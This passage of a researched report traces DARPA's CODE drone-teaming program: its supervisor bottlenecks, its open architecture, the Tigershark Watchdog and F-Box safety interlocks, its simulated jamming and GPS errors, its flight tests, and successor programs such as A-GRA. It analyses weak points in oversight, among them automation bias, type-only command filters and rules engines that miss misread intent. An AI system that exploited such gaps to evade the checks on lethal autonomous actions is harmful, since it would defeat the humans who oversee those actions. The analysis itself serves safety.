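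These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of decisions matters more than the number of aircraft. Commanding drones in groups reduces the number of orders, but not the number of strike approvals if each target still needs its own. DARPA could relieve that bottleneck only by making each decision quicker or letting the software make more of them.

DARPA was still working on the problem as CODE ended. Its *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) reported on another program, OFFSET, which tested large swarms of air and ground robots for fighting in cities. The agency awarded contracts for the next round of that work, which focused on how people and swarms could work together.

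A supervisor can also keep up by accepting the machine's recommendations without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. In April 2026 the advocacy group ARI argued that this bias, combined with short decision times, turns human supervision into "rubber-stamping." It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defense and waivers for commanders.

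With a five-second minimum for each target, reviewing six targets would take at least 30 seconds, longer than the 10 to 19 seconds in which CODE's 50-kilobit link could deliver six pictures. Yet five seconds is very little time to study a fuzzy photo, a confidence figure and a damage diagram. The minimum also doesn't guarantee attention, because a supervisor who has just seen 40 correct recommendations may simply wait for the button to work.

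### Plain-language command in 2026

The Pentagon is now paying for a more ambitious version of CODE's interface. On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator." According to DIU (2026), the software must turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of different machines. Companies compete in a series of sprints and drop out if they fail one.

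The aim is to let any service member give the orders in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). CODE was planned for a mission commander in charge of one team of aircraft, while the new software is also meant for vehicles on land and water. In November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). An officer involved said the work would reduce operators' workload, as DARPA had said of CODE.

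Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wants commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. That is close to Miller's list of goals, prohibitions, requirements and policies. But a play's meaning is set in advance for both the person and the software, while an ordinary sentence needs interpretation. "Clear the valley" could mean search it, leave it or attack everything in it.

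*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI in which language models translate a person's intent into a formal internal language. A separate rules engine can block any action that breaks a hard limit, and the person approves consequential actions. The company has used the system to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Miller's playbook had a similar division of labor, with a planner checking each order before the aircraft received it.

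But a rules engine can only catch an order that breaks a rule. If the model interprets "clear the valley" as an attack when the commander wanted a search, and the rules allow an attack, the order will pass the check. The commander then has to notice the mistake when the software repeats the order back or asks for approval.

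## How the software was fitted to existing aircraft and tested

CODE's planning software and supervisor interface had to work with aircraft the military already owned, each with its own autopilot, radios and message formats. DARPA therefore made connecting CODE to the aircraft a research topic in itself, and the first flight tests largely aimed to get that connection working.

### Why DARPA wanted an open architecture

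In its 2015 notice, DARPA wrote that it wanted the whole community of drone and autonomy researchers to be able to contribute to CODE. Published interfaces let a university add a better search algorithm without access to the rest of the software, and let a drone maker change an autopilot without rewriting the search algorithm.

Cost was another reason. DARPA wanted "affordable retrofit into existing platforms," which is possible only if engineers don't have to rebuild the software for every model of drone.

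The government also owned CODE, so it could give the software to a company that had not developed it, as it did with General Atomics in 2020. When a company publishes its interfaces but owns the software behind them, the military has to go back to that company for changes.

The services already had standards of this kind, but the Army and Navy used one pair and the Air Force another:

- **FACE** (Future Airborne Capability Environment, Army and Navy) defines the interfaces between a program and the aircraft computer it runs on, so that the program can move to a different computer with few changes.
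- **UCS** (Unmanned Control Segment, Army and Navy) divides a ground control station's software into separate services, such as vehicle control and mission planning, which different companies can supply.
- **OMS** (Open Mission Systems, Air Force) provides a common layer through which sensors, other equipment and software exchange messages. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, a page on the Air Force's portal for such standards, calls the parts "Units of Replaceability."
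- **CMCC** (Common Mission Command and Control, Air Force) appears to cover the command side. Little about it is public, but Lockheed Martin's *OMS Infographic* shows it with a ground station in OMS experiments.

In Phase 2, DARPA planned to build a first group of behaviors in each of the two architectures. DARPA didn't explain why, but all three services were possible users, and software written for one pair of standards would have had to be converted for the other. Using both was also a good test of portability, because a search behavior that runs in both architectures can't depend on features unique to one of them. But the program had to do some of the work twice.

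### One command's path through a Tigershark

*The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes how engineers fitted CODE to the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light, inexpensive drone with a single engine that pushes from behind. The added equipment sat on one tray in the main equipment bay. It included a separate radio that linked each drone to its teammates, the supervisor's station and the test staff, so that CODE's messages stayed off the link the crew used to fly the aircraft.

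Suppose CODE orders a drone to fly to a new search area. The command passes through five stages:

1. The CODE mission computer, assembled from ordinary commercial parts, issues the command in the format of STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for messages between drones and their control stations.
2. Test software on the same computer records the command and, if the test requires it, changes it.
3. The Watchdog, a small separate computer, checks the command against a list of permitted types. It blocks an order to terminate the aircraft, for example. It then translates permitted commands into the autopilot's own format.
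4. The command crosses the F-Box, a switch that is the only connection between CODE's equipment and the aircraft's own network. The switch also limits CODE's traffic so that it can't crowd out messages needed for safe flight.
5. The autopilot carries out the command.

Information about the aircraft's condition returns the same way, and the Watchdog translates it into the NATO format for CODE.

The translation helped with safety and portability. The autopilot couldn't read CODE's messages, so a faulty command could reach it only through the Watchdog. To move CODE to an aircraft with a different autopilot, engineers could write a new translator and leave the planning software unchanged. But a filter that checks only the type of command would let through an order to fly to the wrong place if that type was permitted, and the crew would have to notice the mistake.

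The F-Box also monitored the crew's control link with the aircraft. If the link failed for longer than a set time, the switch disconnected CODE, and the Tigershark followed its normal procedure for regaining contact. This was a sensible precaution with experimental software, but it meant that, with the 2017 equipment, CODE could not have kept flying the aircraft through a real, lasting loss of that link. The tests therefore had to simulate the loss of communications while the control link kept working.

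### Simulated jamming, false positions and targets

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied the simulation, which it called the White Force Network. In military exercises, "white" usually means the neutral staff who run the exercise. Everything that entered or left the CODE software passed through the network's onboard program, which could delete, change or add messages.

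Much of the testing was simulated, partly for safety, since jamming a flying drone's GPS could make it crash, and partly because of the number of participants needed. Scheidt and colleagues wrote that a full test of autonomy might need hundreds or thousands of independent actors, and asked whether anyone would use a real student in a real hang glider to test whether a drone could avoid one.

Computers on the ground modeled the targets, air defenses and jammers. To keep radio traffic low, they sent each drone only the events close enough to affect it. The onboard program had to apply the effects more than 50 times a second, because late data could give one drone a different picture from its teammates' and spoil the test.

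The network simulated jamming by calculating a jammer's range from its power and position, then deleting messages before they reached CODE on any drone within that range. A drone could start receiving again by flying out of range.

When a drone came too close to a simulated GPS jammer, the network added a growing error to the position it reported to CODE, as if the drone were relying on its motion sensors alone. The autopilot still had the true GPS position so that the aircraft stayed safe, but this could hide CODE's mistakes.

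Suppose the network has shifted the position reported to CODE 300 meters too far east, and CODE orders the drone to a target's coordinates. The autopilot uses true GPS, so it would fly straight to the target and the error would have no effect. The test software therefore moves the commanded destination 300 meters west, and the drone misses the target by that distance, as it would with a real navigation error. If CODE has detected the error, perhaps by measuring the drone's distance from teammates, it aims 300 meters farther east. The software still moves the destination 300 meters west, so the drone reaches the target.

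This is a clever way to make false navigation affect the actual flight. But in 2017, the network used only the distance to the jammer to determine whether GPS worked. Real jamming also depends on terrain, antennas and the direction the aircraft is facing, and it can come and go.

Scheidt and colleagues planned to add simulated targets to the drones' sensor data in the next phase. The network would insert each target after the recognition software had turned the camera's images into a list of objects. It could also remove a real vehicle from the list after a simulated weapon had "destroyed" it, so that the drones would not attack it again. Inserting targets at this stage would avoid the need to generate realistic images in flight, but it would skip the hard step of recognizing a target in an image. A successful search would therefore be evidence that the drones could plan and cooperate, but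 not that they could tell a launcher from a truck.

### Flights at China Lake and Yuma

A "virtual" drone in these tests was a simulated aircraft running the real CODE software, so it planned and exchanged messages as a flying one would.

| Test | Drones | Design |
|---|---|---|
| China Lake, California, April to May 2017 | One or two live drones planned, plus several virtual ones | Two major test events for each of the two contractors |
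| Yuma, Arizona, 2018 | Up to six live and 24 virtual | Three weeks of ground and flight tests |
| Yuma, Arizona, February 2019 | Six live, plus up to 14 virtual (DARPA) or 24 (APL) | Four demonstration runs |

At China Lake, both contractors wrote a detailed test method for each required capability. In an example from Scheidt and colleagues, a Tigershark follows preset waypoints into a marked area, avoids obstacles, circles points of interest to gather information and leaves by another route. On the way, it comes within reach of a simulated jammer. According to DARPA, the software controlled the aircraft's direction, altitude, speed and sensors.

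Configuring the mission computers was one of the most persistent problems. Their operating systems and settings kept changing, and the staff struggled until the end of the phase to keep firewalls and network ports consistent. This matters because CODE was meant to be easy to retrofit, and each new aircraft adds more settings to get right.

The accounts of the 2017 results differ in tone. Scheidt and colleagues wrote that Phase 2 had demonstrated the teamwork needed to operate without communications or GPS. Ledé said only that the flights had exceeded their objectives "to stand up the infrastructure" and showed "promising progress" toward the teamwork CODE was meant to provide. Ledé's account is probably more reliable, because Scheidt's paper was about the test network, and its clearest finding was that the network had met its requirements.

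The Yuma tests in 2018 were much more ambitious. The drones stood in for strike aircraft and faced pop-up targets and simulated air defenses. They also had to operate without communications and GPS "for extended periods," Wierzbanowski told DARPA. By then the developers had also added third-party algorithms to the software, which was one of the original reasons for its open architecture.

For the final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigersharks took off one by one while the demonstration team followed them on a map in a small operations center beside the runway. Over four runs, the staff activated different virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. Most of the aircraft were also virtual, but the sources differ on how many. DARPA reported as many as 14, whereas Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* gives 24. APL may have repeated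 the figure from 2018, or the two organizations may have counted differently.

### How much the tests proved

The tests showed that CODE could control real aircraft and that a team could keep sharing information and dividing work after losing contact with its supervisor. Flying six drones at once was an achievement because radios fail, messages arrive late and aircraft drift off course in ways that a simulation may miss. The virtual drones provided some evidence that the software could handle a larger team, but they did not show that 30 aircraft could communicate over real radios.

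DARPA reported that the drones carried out their mission objectives in 2019, but it published no success rates, navigation errors or counts of missed targets, so it is hard to judge how well the team performed. Even four successful runs out of four would be weak evidence of reliability, because a team that failed a third of its missions would still succeed four times in a row about 20% of the time.

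The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so DARPA scaled down the simulated threats to match. Scaling can keep the timing realistic, because a drone flying at a tenth of the speed has the same time to react to a missile with a tenth of the range. But the shorter distances also make it easier for the drones to reach each other by radio.

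The tests also did not show that one person could replace several crews, since they needed many more people than the single supervisor in DARPA's concept. In 2017, a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission commander were responsible for the Tigershark's safe flight. A test conductor, an operator for the White Force Network and the contractor's own CODE operators worked alongside them. The CODE operators were supposed to keep the software within acceptable limits without constantly tuning it to improve its performance, which makes the results more credible.

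D'Amico and Young, who worked on testing autonomy at APL, answered "NO" to fully autonomous drones of Groups 3 to 5 in the near term in *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, slides that the Navy cleared for release in 2018. The US military sorts its drones into five groups, mainly by size, and the Tigershark belongs to Group 3. CODE required less than full autonomy because it kept a supervisor, but D'Amico and Young also warned that nobody would adopt autonomy without rigorous testing.

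### From the Navy to General Atomics

Naval Air Systems Command set up a laboratory and a repository of CODE's algorithms before DARPA's part ended. According to DARPA, the Command offered the other services a development environment with security arrangements already in place. Reed Young, APL's program manager for robotics and autonomy, mentioned "several ongoing spin-offs" but didn't name them.

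The clearest public example of CODE's later use comes from General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), which makes the Predator. According to GA-ASI (2020), CODE controlled the maneuvers of its jet-powered Avenger drone for more than two hours on October 28, 2020, without traditional pilot input. The government supplied the software. GA-ASI added functions for a coordinated search for other aircraft and ran them on a team of one real and five virtual drones. An operator set the objectives from a small commercial computer. The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission Using An AI* also identified the software as DARPA's.

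This flight is the best evidence that the open architecture worked. Another company, GA-ASI, moved the software from a light propeller drone to a jet and gave it a job for which DARPA had not designed it, since CODE was meant to engage targets on land and at sea. GA-ASI still had to write adapters that carried the operator's orders to the aircraft in the format of Link 16, a widely used military data link. The flight was a better test of portability than of teamwork because only one real drone was in the air.

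In a flight on September 12, 2022, CODE had a different role, as part of the framework that connected newer software to the aircraft. An AI pilot that GA-ASI had trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error, flew the Avenger for nearly 30 minutes and changed course to avoid adversaries. According to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Completely Autonomous UAS Flight Using Avenger MQ-20A* (2022), CODE and the OMS message standard let the AI pilot communicate with a Lockheed Martin infrared sensor. GA-ASI again used CODE and OMS on the Avenger in a later test that involved four aircraft with the sensor.

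After that, the software is harder to trace by name. In November 2023 Scientific Systems, a former CODE contractor, flew its own teamwork software on an Avenger. It used a government-supplied architecture that GA-ASI had enhanced, according to Scientific Systems (2024), which didn't name the architecture. It may have been CODE, but by then the Air Force had also flown other government-owned autonomy software on Avengers. By January 2026 the Avenger was using "the latest government reference autonomy software" to intercept a piloted aircraft and simulate a shot at it, according to GA-ASI (2026).

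### The Air Force's newer architecture

The Air Force is now buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones, while software companies were still competing to supply the autonomy (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). A standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) lets the Air Force choose the aircraft and the software separately.

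A-GRA divides the work much as the Tigershark installation did, where CODE's developers kept the planning software apart from the autopilot. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker supplies "flight autonomy," which performs the primary flight functions, and a software company supplies "mission autonomy," which handles tactics. This lets programmers update the tactics without affecting the aircraft's airworthiness.

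The Air Force has tested software portability on a larger scale than any public test of CODE did. By February 2026, software from RTX Collins was flying on General Atomics' prototype and software from Shield AI on Anduril's, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anduril's aircraft later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a single flight. In July 2026 the Air Force opened the standard to industry through a web portal, whereas the Navy had offered CODE only within the Defense Department.

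A-GRA resembles CODE, but no public source shows that it was derived from CODE. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's announcement of the release, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, doesn't mention CODE. Neither does Open Arsenal's official page on the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. A consortium that included the Air Force developed the interfaces and reference code, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

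The documented predecessor of the CCA program is Skyborg, an Air Force program that developed autonomy software for drones and, according to AFRL's *Skyborg*, passed into CCA. The laboratory credits research "across the DoD" without naming CODE. Trimble reported in *AFRL Taps Leidos To Adapt Sea Hunter Autonomy For Skyborg* that the laboratory hired Leidos to adapt software from Sea Hunter, the Navy's uncrewed ship. This suggests that Skyborg's autonomy software came from Sea Hunter rather than CODE.

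Ideas from CODE could still have reached the newer work in several ways. After running CODE, Ledé advised the Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the program's partners, on autonomy. GA-ASI flew CODE on the Avenger in 2020 as a stand-in for Skyborg. RTX, the parent of Collins, also owns Raytheon, which completed CODE's software. But engineers can reuse an idea, such as separating tactics from flight control, without reusing any software. The Air Force also had its own reasons to want that separation after years of depending on single suppliers.
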